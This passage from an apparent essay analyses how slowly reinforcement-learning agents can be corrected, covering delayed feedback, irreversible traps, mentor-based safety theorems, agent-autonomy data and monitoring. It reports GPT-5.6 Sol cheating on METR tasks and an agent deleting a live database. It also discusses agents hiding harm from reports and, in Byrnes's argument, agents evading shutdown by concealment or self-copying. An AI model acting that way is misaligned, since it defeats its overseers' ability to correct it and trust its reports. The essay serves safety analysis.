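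Suppose a tutoring service chooses between two kinds of lesson for each new student. The average exam result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 with one and 0.5 with the other, so Δ is 0.1. Each result arrives after the service has taught another 1,000 students. The delay adds at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the regret, however long the service runs. With a standard algorithm called UCB1, the rest of the regret is at most 8 ln(n)/0.1 + 0.35.

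| Students taught | Limit on regret without delay | Limit with delay | Cost of the delay per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 737 | 837 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 921 | 1,021 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 1,206 | 0.0001 |

Delay raises the limit on regret by more if payoffs can change in any way from one decision to the next. If the limit on total regret over n decisions is f(n) without delay, a delay of τ decisions raises it to (τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)). For a typical limit of c√n, the new limit is c√((τ + 1)n). With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the limit is about 32 times as high, and the learner may need 1,001 times as many decisions to bring its average regret down to the same level, though the average still falls towards zero. Joulani and colleagues thought that this difference between delay adding to regret and multiplying it was real, but at the time, proofs that no algorithm could do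 better covered only learners that also find out what the other options would have yielded.

These results fit the upper level of Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme quite well. If each setting of the reward is treated as an option and judged by users' later satisfaction, then the delay in complaints adds a limited total loss, which is small per user in a large service. But that average falls because later students get better lessons, which doesn't help the students who got the worse ones.

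The proof for fixed payoffs also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the result, which is often untrue of complaints. If satisfied users respond within a day and users with kidney damage respond after ten years, the service will receive only positive feedback for ten years.

A long delay also limits how strongly a developer can correct an agent. Suppose an agent asks users too many questions, complaints take 10 days to arrive, and each day the developer removes 10 percent of the excess that users report. The excess is gone after 10 days, but the developer is still receiving complaints about the old behaviour and keeps correcting. By day 20 the agent asks too few questions, and the error is half as large as the original one. The error u follows u′(t) = −k × u(t − T), where k is the rate of correction and T is the delay. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*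 (Wang, 2014) shows that the error settles only if kT is below π/2 (about 1.57). According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020), the error shrinks smoothly if kT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), oscillates but dies down between 1/e and π/2, and oscillates more and more widely above π/2. With a 10-day delay, correcting 20 percent a day is therefore too much, and with a 60-day delay the limit is about 2.6 percent a day. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) reports the same trade-off in neural networks trained on out-of-date information, where longer delays required smaller steps. A developer can avoid the oscillations by waiting to see the effect of each change, but this slows the correction further.

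### One trap among ten untested actions

Suppose an agent has ten actions that it has never tried. Nine of them give daily rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The tenth is a trap that ruins the business the agent manages, after which every action earns a reward of 0. The agent knows that there is one trap but not which action it is. Feedback is instant and accurate.

An agent that tries everything is certain to hit the trap, on average between its fifth and sixth attempts. It learns immediately which action was the mistake, but the knowledge is useless by then. From that day on, it gets 0.9 less reward per day than the best action would have given, so its average regret rises towards 0.9 instead of falling towards zero.

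Trying fewer actions helps only partly. If the agent tries m actions at random and then keeps to the best of them, its average payoff in the long run is

(1 − m/10) × m/(m + 1).

The first part is the chance of avoiding the trap, and the second is the average payoff of the best action found if the agent avoids it. The result is highest when m is 2, at about 0.53, and even then the agent has a 20 percent chance of ruin. Someone who could point out the trap in advance would raise the payoff to 0.9 and remove the risk. The formula doesn't include the speed of feedback, so faster feedback alone cannot solve the problem.

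Much of learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state, that somebody resets it after each attempt, or that no single loss can be very large. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped such assumptions and studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. Cohen and his colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer reach any state in which it would be destroyed. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever.

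The usual definition of acting optimally is part of the problem because it requires only that an agent do as well as possible from its present position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this definition, since nothing it could do there would be better.

Real agents start with more information than this. A language model's training data describes many dangers, a world model may predict others, and a company can let an agent make its first mistakes in a simulator. All of this reduces the number of possible traps. But Silver and Sutton want experiential agents partly because they could find strategies that people have missed, and prior evidence is likely to be scarcest for those strategies.

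### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a way to learn about a trap without falling into it. In each round, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, a person or system that shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The chance of getting through all T rounds is

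μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Multiplying the payoffs sets a much stricter standard than averaging them. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 37 percent, and of getting through 10,000, about 1 in 22,000. For a 99 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, the risk per round must be about one in a million.

The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. This is realistic, since a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely does not find out how likely a crash was.

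Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough and the share of rounds in which it asks its mentor a question falls towards zero. This is true even if the mentor could avoid a catastrophe with certainty and the agent knows all the situations in advance.

The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk. Which one is safe varies independently between sections, so an answer in one section is no guide to any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. With this many sections, a wrong action carries an average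 risk of up to 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to

1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/40,000 = 11.25,

so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Each mistake was tiny, but the agent had no way of finding out that it was making them.

### When questions can become rare

A world in which every section has its own unrelated answer is an extreme case, because safe behaviour usually follows some pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that questions can become rare if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a set of possible rules that includes the mentor's, and this set must have a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of situations for which the set contains a rule matching every possible combination of answers.

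For example, suppose a doctor approves ibuprofen only for users whose kidney function is above some threshold, and the agent doesn't know the threshold. The set of possible threshold rules has a VC dimension of 1. For any one user, some thresholds allow the drug and others rule it out. But with two users, no threshold allows it for the one with weaker kidneys and rules it out for the other. The agent can therefore apply the doctor's answer about one user to many others. In the worst-case proof, the VC dimension grew with the number of sections.

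The situations must also be spread out enough that an opponent cannot aim each new one at the point where the agent is unsure. If an opponent can do that, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes the opponent could force on the best possible learner. Threshold rules can fail this stricter requirement, because the opponent can keep choosing values between the highest known refusal and the lowest known approval.

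Under this algorithm, the agent mostly follows rules that fit the mentor's past answers, and it occasionally asks a question at random to improve the fit. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Learning the rule limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with a question and the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with following the mentor throughout, both fall towards zero.

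This theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it leaves out any reward the agent loses by ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to environments where the agent cannot return from some states and nobody resets it. Regret there is the total reward the mentor would have earned acting on its own from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. If the agent enters a trap on the first day and the mentor would not have, the agent's regret grows on every later day.

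The proof splits this regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor and the loss from reaching worse states. An agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense stays close enough to the mentor's path to limit both losses. Over T rounds, its regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in a version of the earlier problem that adds up the risks instead of multiplying the payoffs. Since the regret in the earlier problem falls towards zero as T grows, the average regret per round in the new problem does too.

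The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the limits on both regret and questions grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this limit allows the agent to ask questions in about 3 percent of a million rounds when n is 1, 53 percent when n is 10 and 93 percent when n is 100. When n is 10, lowering the share to 1 percent would take 10⁴⁴ rounds. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. But Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could improve it considerably.

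Unlike Silver and Sutton's agent, the agent in these theorems ignores its own rewards and learns only from what the mentor would do. Silver and Sutton would call the mentor's answers human prejudgement, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will come close to the mentor's level. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that can do better. It leaves exploration to its mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and in a simple simulation it outperformed the mentor. The mentor still has the dangerous job of deciding what is safe to try.

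### Whether a user can be the mentor

The theorems assume that the mentor always answers before the agent acts, and that the environment doesn't change while the agent waits. Some commercial products ask the user for approval, but a user who is asleep cannot answer, and one who gets 200 questions a day may not read them. An agent managing payments overnight would have to wait until morning or act without advice.

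The mentor also has to know which action is safe, and users know this for some questions but not others. The founder of PocketOS would presumably have said no if the coding agent had asked to delete the company's live database. But the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide would probably have approved its purchase. Experts can also be wrong. An agent that followed the advice of many cardiologists in the mid-1980s would have given patients the dangerous drugs for extra heartbeats.

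The theorems do not require a perfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor it has. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, that guarantee offers little protection. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. A health assistant would therefore need a doctor, not just the user, to answer many of its questions.

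The agent must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations. The papers call this *local generalization* and write it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the present situation, x′ is an earlier one, m gives the mentor's action, and L is a constant. The formula means that using the mentor's action from x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Without an assumption like this, the problem can be impossible to solve even if the mentor follows a simple rule.

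Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption could hold only if the agent's measure of similarity put the two spots far apart. Commercial agents face many such jumps. A command to delete a test database may differ by a single word from a command to delete a live one. Two users may have the same heart rate, sleep and step count even though only one has kidney disease, and an agent with no information about the disease will treat them alike.

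The theorems assume that the agent sees everything relevant and measures these distances perfectly, but reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a set the agent knows. A person's preferences about email might come close to this, but nobody can list in advance all the rules a user might apply to health, money and work. Users also change their minds.

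A typical user therefore meets these conditions only for some narrow tasks. An agent that files expenses under a company's written policy could have a competent mentor and a manageable set of rules, but a general assistant usually has neither.

### Being careful without a mentor

An agent with nobody to ask for help can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this case, partly because it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor. In each round the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy that works well in familiar situations. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

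They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough and the possible loss grows with unfamiliarity. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret will fall towards zero, because the agent may miss a gain every time it does nothing, while acting even once may be disastrous. Doing nothing has no option value here, since the agent learns nothing from it.

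Liaw and Plaut also give an algorithm that succeeds if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution. It acts only in situations that are familiar enough and where the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. This works because they assume that rewards change gradually between similar situations, so there is some warning before harm becomes severe. A drug whose side effects grow gradually with the dose may fit this assumption, but one that kills some users at the first dose does not. The algorithm also needs doing nothing to be safe, which is true when leaving an email unsent but not when driving in the fast lane of a motorway.

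### Changing the environment after delayed harm

A developer can also change how the agent's surroundings respond to it. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) applies this idea to platforms, such as content recommenders, where harm shows up late. A misleading post may attract clicks immediately and cause harm later. The system penalises such content when signs of harm arrive, but the penalty fades once those signs stop, and the post can then spread again.

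The proposed method keeps a record of harm for each part of the platform. Some of the record fades, while the rest, which Hiremath calls a scar, is permanent in the main version. The platform then makes content less likely to reach parts with a bad record. With the paper's settings, a scar of size 1 multiplies the weight of a harmful part by e^(−2), or about 0.14. If the content had an even chance of going to a harmful or a harmless part, the scar would cut its chance of reaching the harmful one from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

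Hiremath tested this on simulated networks in which content spreads from node to node, as a post might spread between users. The signal of harm arrived 50 steps late. The content spread for 500 steps, the system ran without it for 200, and then the same content returned for another 500. Hiremath kept the agent's behaviour fixed throughout and wiped its memory, but not the platform's record, before the content returned. The results on networks of 250 nodes were as follows.

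| Method | Peak reach the second time, relative to the first | Reward, relative to an agent trained only for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained only for reward | 1.08 | 100% |
| Agent sees the harm record, but the platform does not use it | 0.98 | 96% |
| Blocking actions that seem risky | 0.78 | 82% |
| Platform uses the harm record | 0.33 | 82% |
| Same, but switched off when the content returns | 0.91 | 82% |

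The last two rows are good evidence that the change to the platform caused the improvement, since the agent and the record were the same in both. The comparison with ordinary agents is less informative. Hiremath proves that a fixed agent with a wiped memory will on average produce the same spread twice if the platform responds as before. This follows almost directly from the test's design, which rules out reward correction by not letting the agent change. The main score is also a ratio, so an agent that kept the harmful content from spreading much both times would still score about 1.

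The method needs a platform that controls what reaches whom, as a recommender does. A health assistant has no such control over what a drug does in the body. The platform also has to trace harm to its source. In the simulation it could identify exactly which nodes had been active 50 steps earlier, but a real company might have to guess which of a thousand posts led someone to stop taking their medicine. Even in simulation, the platform has no record to act on until the first wave of content has done its harm. Hiremath warns that a biased or noisy signal could turn a mistake into a lasting restriction. A version with slowly fading scars reduces this danger and did nearly as well, with a ratio of 0.38. The paper is still a draft, with an unfinished entry in its reference list, and all its results come from simulations.

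## Correction speed and long-running agents

If a user judges an agent's work only when the agent has finished, the correction lag is at least as long as the rest of the run. An agent that makes a harmful choice in the first minute of a one-hour job can build on it for another 59 minutes. A health assistant that makes one in the first week of a six-month plan has more than five months to do the same. Faster retraining doesn't shorten this part of the delay, which grows as agents work alone for longer unless somebody checks their work before the end.

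For now, most runs are much shorter than most correction lags. In early 2026, only about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted 45 minutes or more. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, and Anthropic took at least 72 days to discover the incidents for which it gave dates. A correction therefore usually comes after the run that did the damage, so it can prevent harm only in later runs. The figures for correction lags come from single incidents and products, so it is still unknown whether lags are shrinking as fast as runs are growing.

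### How long agents work alone

The figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used its models in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from customers' agents and analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records, so they used Claude to classify them.

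A turn ran from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

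If the longest turns had kept doubling every three months, they would have reached 72 days in a little under three years, though the decline after January is a good reason not to rely on that extrapolation. But the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks part of it came from users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The company concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. If so, runs could lengthen quickly without a new model. Some multi-agent systems already worked for hours.

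People also supervised complex work less closely than simple work. A human was involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

As users gained experience with Claude Code, they seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for problems instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

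Interrupting an agent is the fastest correction available because it takes seconds and needs no retraining, but it doesn't change the reward. Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. Claude also stopped by itself, and on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting. These interruptions and stops shorten the delay in correction considerably, but only when a user is at the keyboard.

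The harm an agent can do before a fault is corrected depends on how much people use it, as well as on how long each run lasts. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that rate, a fault that went unnoticed for 72 days among 1,000 users would be active for about 200,000 hours of use in total, even if no single turn lasted more than a minute.

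### Task difficulty and running time

METR's *time horizon*, the best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks, is the length of task that an AI agent is likely to complete. Length here means the time a skilled human needs, not the agent's running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task in one hour that would take a person five.

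METR gives its agents software, machine learning and security tasks, most of which human experts have also done against the clock. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which in its usual form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put h at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. If β were 1, that model would succeed 80 percent of the time on 75-minute tasks and 99 percent of the time on three-minute tasks. Most failures do no harm, but a user who hands over an irreversible job needs a success rate closer to 99 percent than to 80. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks.

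METR's test has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models, since only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

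METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful.

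Two critics warn against reading too much into the trend, which Newsroom America describes as a doubling every four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

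There is good evidence that agents can do harder tasks than they could a year ago, but much weaker evidence about how long they will soon work without supervision. That time depends on what users are willing to delegate as well as on the agents' ability.

### Irreversible actions in a long run

Claude judged that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. That sounds small, but a long run contains many calls. If each call had the same 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n calls would be

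1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which is 8 percent for 10 calls, 55 percent for 100 and 98 percent for 500.

This figure includes irreversible actions that do no harm. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what somebody wanted. If one irreversible action in a thousand did serious harm, the chance of serious harm in a run of 500 calls would be about 0.4 percent. One user might accept that risk, but a million such runs would cause about 4,000 serious harms.

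The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The researchers sampled single calls and couldn't reliably join them into whole runs, so they couldn't tell how irreversible actions were spread across runs. If 2 percent of runs belonged to agents that write to customers, 40 percent of those agents' calls sent something, and no other agent did anything irreversible, the average would still be 0.8 percent. But only 2 percent of 100-call runs would contain an irreversible action, instead of 55 percent. Some of the calls may also have been simulations or security tests.

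Rare actions add up quickly in long runs. A user who approves an agent's work once every 500 calls may be approving several irreversible actions after the fact. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can undo a great deal, so the share of irreversible actions could be quite different in medicine or finance.

### What long tasks do to feedback

A user who works with an agent for eight hours could respond up to 640 times if each turn lasted 45 seconds, but only about ten times if each lasted 45 minutes. If a task takes a month, the user may respond only once. Feedback on a finished job may show more clearly whether the job went well, as Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect, but it usually shows less clearly which step went wrong.

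Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and the user gives one score at the end. Each step moves the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one particular bad habit lowers it by 1. The random effects of 200 steps add up to a standard deviation of 0.5 × √200, or about 7, which easily hides the effect of the habit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer would have to compare about

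7.85 × 2 × 200 × 0.5² / 1² = 785

runs with the habit and 785 without it. If the user scored each step separately, four of each would be enough. A company whose customers ran 100 such jobs a month would need nearly 16 months to collect the data from final scores.

Written complaints can be much better than scores at showing which step went wrong. For example, a customer might write that the agent emailed the wrong client on Tuesday. A good value function would also help, if it had learned from enough similar jobs to detect partway through that one was going badly.

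Slow feedback is also a problem for developers when they train agents. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has improved AI most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Agents are therefore less capable at tasks with slow feedback, as well as harder to correct. This gives some protection if companies wait to deploy agents until they are good, but not if companies deploy weak agents because nobody has noticed how weak they are.

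More accurate feedback can take longer to give. In a discussion below his essay criticising Silver and Sutton's scheme, Byrnes considers a person who rewards an agent for a plausible plan and regrets it when the plan fails. He suggests withholding the reward until the person is sure that the plan worked, or providing an undo option that rolls back whatever the agent learned from the mistaken reward. This should make rewards more accurate, but the agent may keep acting on similar plans during the wait, and the undo option would not reverse those actions.

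### Plans that a later correction cannot reach

Developers now fix reinforcement learning agents through what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop. They train an agent and watch it, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He calls this a great approach for today's agents and expects it to keep working for a while, but he argues that it will eventually fail in a way that can't be reversed.

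The first part of the argument is that an agent's value function can disagree with its reward, especially about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. The value function judges a plan before there is any outcome to reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to regard taking it as a bad idea, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. That learned judgement protects them, but an AI agent's value function could just as easily approve a plan that would have received a negative reward.

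One bad result may not even be enough to change the agent's mind. In a simple learning rule, the agent moves its estimate V part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

V_new = V + α(r − V).

Suppose the agent values a plan at 10, the real result is −50 and the learning rate α is 0.1. After the first attempt, the estimate falls only to 4, so the agent may still prefer the plan to doing nothing. A second bad result lowers the estimate to −1.4. A larger α would correct the estimate faster but also make the agent overreact to chance results. If the plan destroys the only copy of something, even an immediate and complete update would come too late to prevent the loss.

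The second part concerns agents that plan much better than today's. If a programmer is likely to switch the agent off or edit it, a capable enough agent will plan around this like any other obstacle, much as a person packs a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. The agent might hide what it is doing, or gather resources and copy itself somewhere the programmer can't reach.

Long horizons strengthen this incentive. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day under its present reward, and a correction on day 60 would cut this to 0.2 points a day, still measured by the present reward. An agent that plans one day ahead gains nothing by preventing the correction, but one that plans a year ahead stands to lose 0.8 × 305 = 244 of its 365 points. This assumes that the agent judges the future by its present reward, can foresee the correction, and has nothing in its reward that makes it value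 being corrected.

Byrnes considers giving the agent short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. He thinks this might work, but the agent would lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He also thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for AI with general human-like abilities, so he doesn't regard short-term goals as a solution.

He concedes in the discussion that situations seldom stay unfamiliar for long to an agent that keeps learning, because each new thing it tries becomes part of its experience. The mistakes of its value function should therefore mostly correct themselves. He names two exceptions, irreversible actions and states that the agent deliberately avoids exploring. The first is the trap from learning theory, where the agent learns from its mistake but can no longer use what it learned.

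The first part of the argument follows from how such agents choose plans, and it applies to ordinary agents and mistakes. The second part is a prediction about agents that do not yet exist, and it depends on what goals they would learn and how capable they would be. Byrnes says that a kind answer from a present-day language model is some evidence of good behaviour, because the model learned its habits from human writing. He does not expect agents trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning to have those habits.

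### Sutton's position and Byrnes's answer

Sutton replied to the essay on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. In longer public statements, Sutton has questioned whether people should aim to keep control of advanced AI at all. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a Toronto conference in 2023 that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant such agents autonomy one day. In a later talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton pointed out that the AIs people fear don't exist yet, and asked whether the threat came from the AIs or from people's suspicion of anything unfamiliar.

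Byrnes replies that engineers can learn a lot about an algorithm before anyone builds it, as Silver and Sutton do throughout their chapter. He also objects that Sutton seems to offer only two choices, building superintelligent AI as fast as possible or banning it forever under a global dictatorship. A third choice is to find a reward that would make such an AI care about people. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, although nobody has found it.

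Sutton's view is hard to reconcile with the chapter's case for safety, which relies on people being able to change an agent's reward. Someone could consistently want correction now and autonomy later, but the correction scheme would first have to work well enough to show which agents deserved autonomy. An agent that hid its faults would most easily appear to deserve it.

### The slowness of the physical world

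Silver and Sutton expect slow real-world experiments to limit the pace of progress, which is plausible for physical technology. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years are spent on trials, an AI that does everything else ten times faster reduces the total only to 6.4 years.

Long trials delay each project much more than they limit the number of projects, because companies can run trials side by side. Suppose a company releases one new compound a year, and a certain kind of harm shows up ten years after release. By the time anyone sees the harm, ten compounds are in use. If AI lets the company design and release one a month, with trials as long as before, it would have 120 compounds to withdraw instead of ten.

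Physical experiments slow research even less when it happens mostly on computers. METR has estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, but it suggests that physical experiments are not holding back AI research very much at present.

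Faster research could shorten correction lags too, since the tools that speed up research can also find faults and write fixes. But it can make a correction obsolete before it arrives. If a company replaces its model every three months and a harm takes nine months to discover, the correction comes three models late. It will help only if the company knows whether the later models have the same fault.

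### Monitors that react in seconds

Automated monitoring is more promising than the physical brake. Suppose an agent makes a tool call every ten seconds and starts to go wrong. If the user comes back after 45 minutes, the agent will have made 270 more calls, and about two of them will be irreversible if the average of 0.8 percent applies. A monitor that stops the agent within a minute allows six more calls, with about a 5 percent chance that at least one is irreversible. Stopping the agent this quickly would greatly reduce harm that repeats or builds up.

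Anthropic found its first three cases of unauthorised access within about a day of starting to look, after months in which nobody had looked. Continuous monitoring would remove most of that delay if it could detect such cases.

Deciding what an alert means can still be slow. When METR tests a model, it uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people check the flagged runs. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break. The three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol came from different ways of counting the cheating METR had detected.

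A monitor also covers only part of what happens. Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so a company in its position may miss a harm that takes several harmless-looking steps. When Claude misjudged human involvement, it tended to identify supervision where there was none, which is the more dangerous error for a safety monitor. Monitoring an agent's actions also cannot detect physical harm to a user, such as the onset of kidney failure.

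### Finding faults while they are small

Gradual deployment lets people discover faults while agents have little power and few users. The slow growth in agents' autonomy is reasonably consistent with this approach. Inside Anthropic, users gave Claude Code more freedom as it improved. Its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

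But users can gain confidence much faster than they gain evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, someone who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can be fairly sure only that the rate is below about 1 in 250 sessions. If that person then gives the agent longer and more valuable tasks, the earlier sessions are even weaker evidence of the new risk.

Byrnes also worries that developers will mishandle early warnings. An agent might try to conceal dangerous behaviour and fail, which would be a valuable warning. He expects developers to adjust the reward until the behaviour disappears, congratulate themselves, and carry on, which would remove the warnings without fixing the cause.

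A commenter on the essay replied that developers may have to solve this problem anyway, because agents that keep producing papers that look good but are wrong, and software that passes its tests but doesn't work, will not become very capable until someone finds a lasting fix. Byrnes doubts this, because a company can wait and inspect its bank account to check whether an agent has earned it a billion dollars. It can train the agent on that result without learning what the agent would do if it could seize control of its own reward. Another commenter thought that much depends on when the patches stop working, and that the dangerous time is soon after AI becomes able to automate AI research. If they fail earlier, companies will be forced to invest in safety, and if they fail much later, AI may already have helped with the problem.

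Gradual deployment is supposed to reveal faults like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR caught the cheating in a test, where the direct harm was an unusable measurement. OpenAI could train a later model until such tests no longer detected cheating, but that model might have learned to cheat less visibly instead of stopping, and its test score would look the same either way.

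## Checks before an irreversible action

The correction lag doesn't matter if a check stops the harmful action before it happens. The check can come from the agent's own world model, a separate program, a person's approval or a penalty in the reward. All of these depend on someone or something predicting the harm, because there is no outcome to measure yet.

### Predicting the complaint

Silver and Sutton's design partly addresses the objection that complaints come too late. The agent's world model predicts what the user will say, so it can predict a complaint before anyone makes it. After one complaint about a deleted file, the agent might expect the user to object to losing photos or medical records too, and avoid deleting them.

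The agent feeds a possible action and its recent history into the world model, which predicts what would happen, including the user's reaction. The reward network scores that prediction, and the agent drops the action if the score is too low. Suppose a coding agent could fix a login error by deleting a database. The fix is worth 5 points, and losing live data would subtract 1,000. If the world model predicts a 2 percent chance that the database is live, the expected score is 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15, and the agent looks for another fix. If it predicts a 0.1 percent chance, the expected score is 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 4, and the agent deletes the database. Underestimating this one small probability can therefore lead the agent to delete live data.

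Predicting complaints also misses any harm that people don't notice. Most of the heart attack survivors who took flecainide had nothing to complain about, so even a perfect forecast of their feedback would have been favourable. And an agent can avoid complaints by hiding harm instead of preventing it, for instance by leaving a deletion out of its report. The agent therefore needs to predict the damage as well as people's reaction to it.

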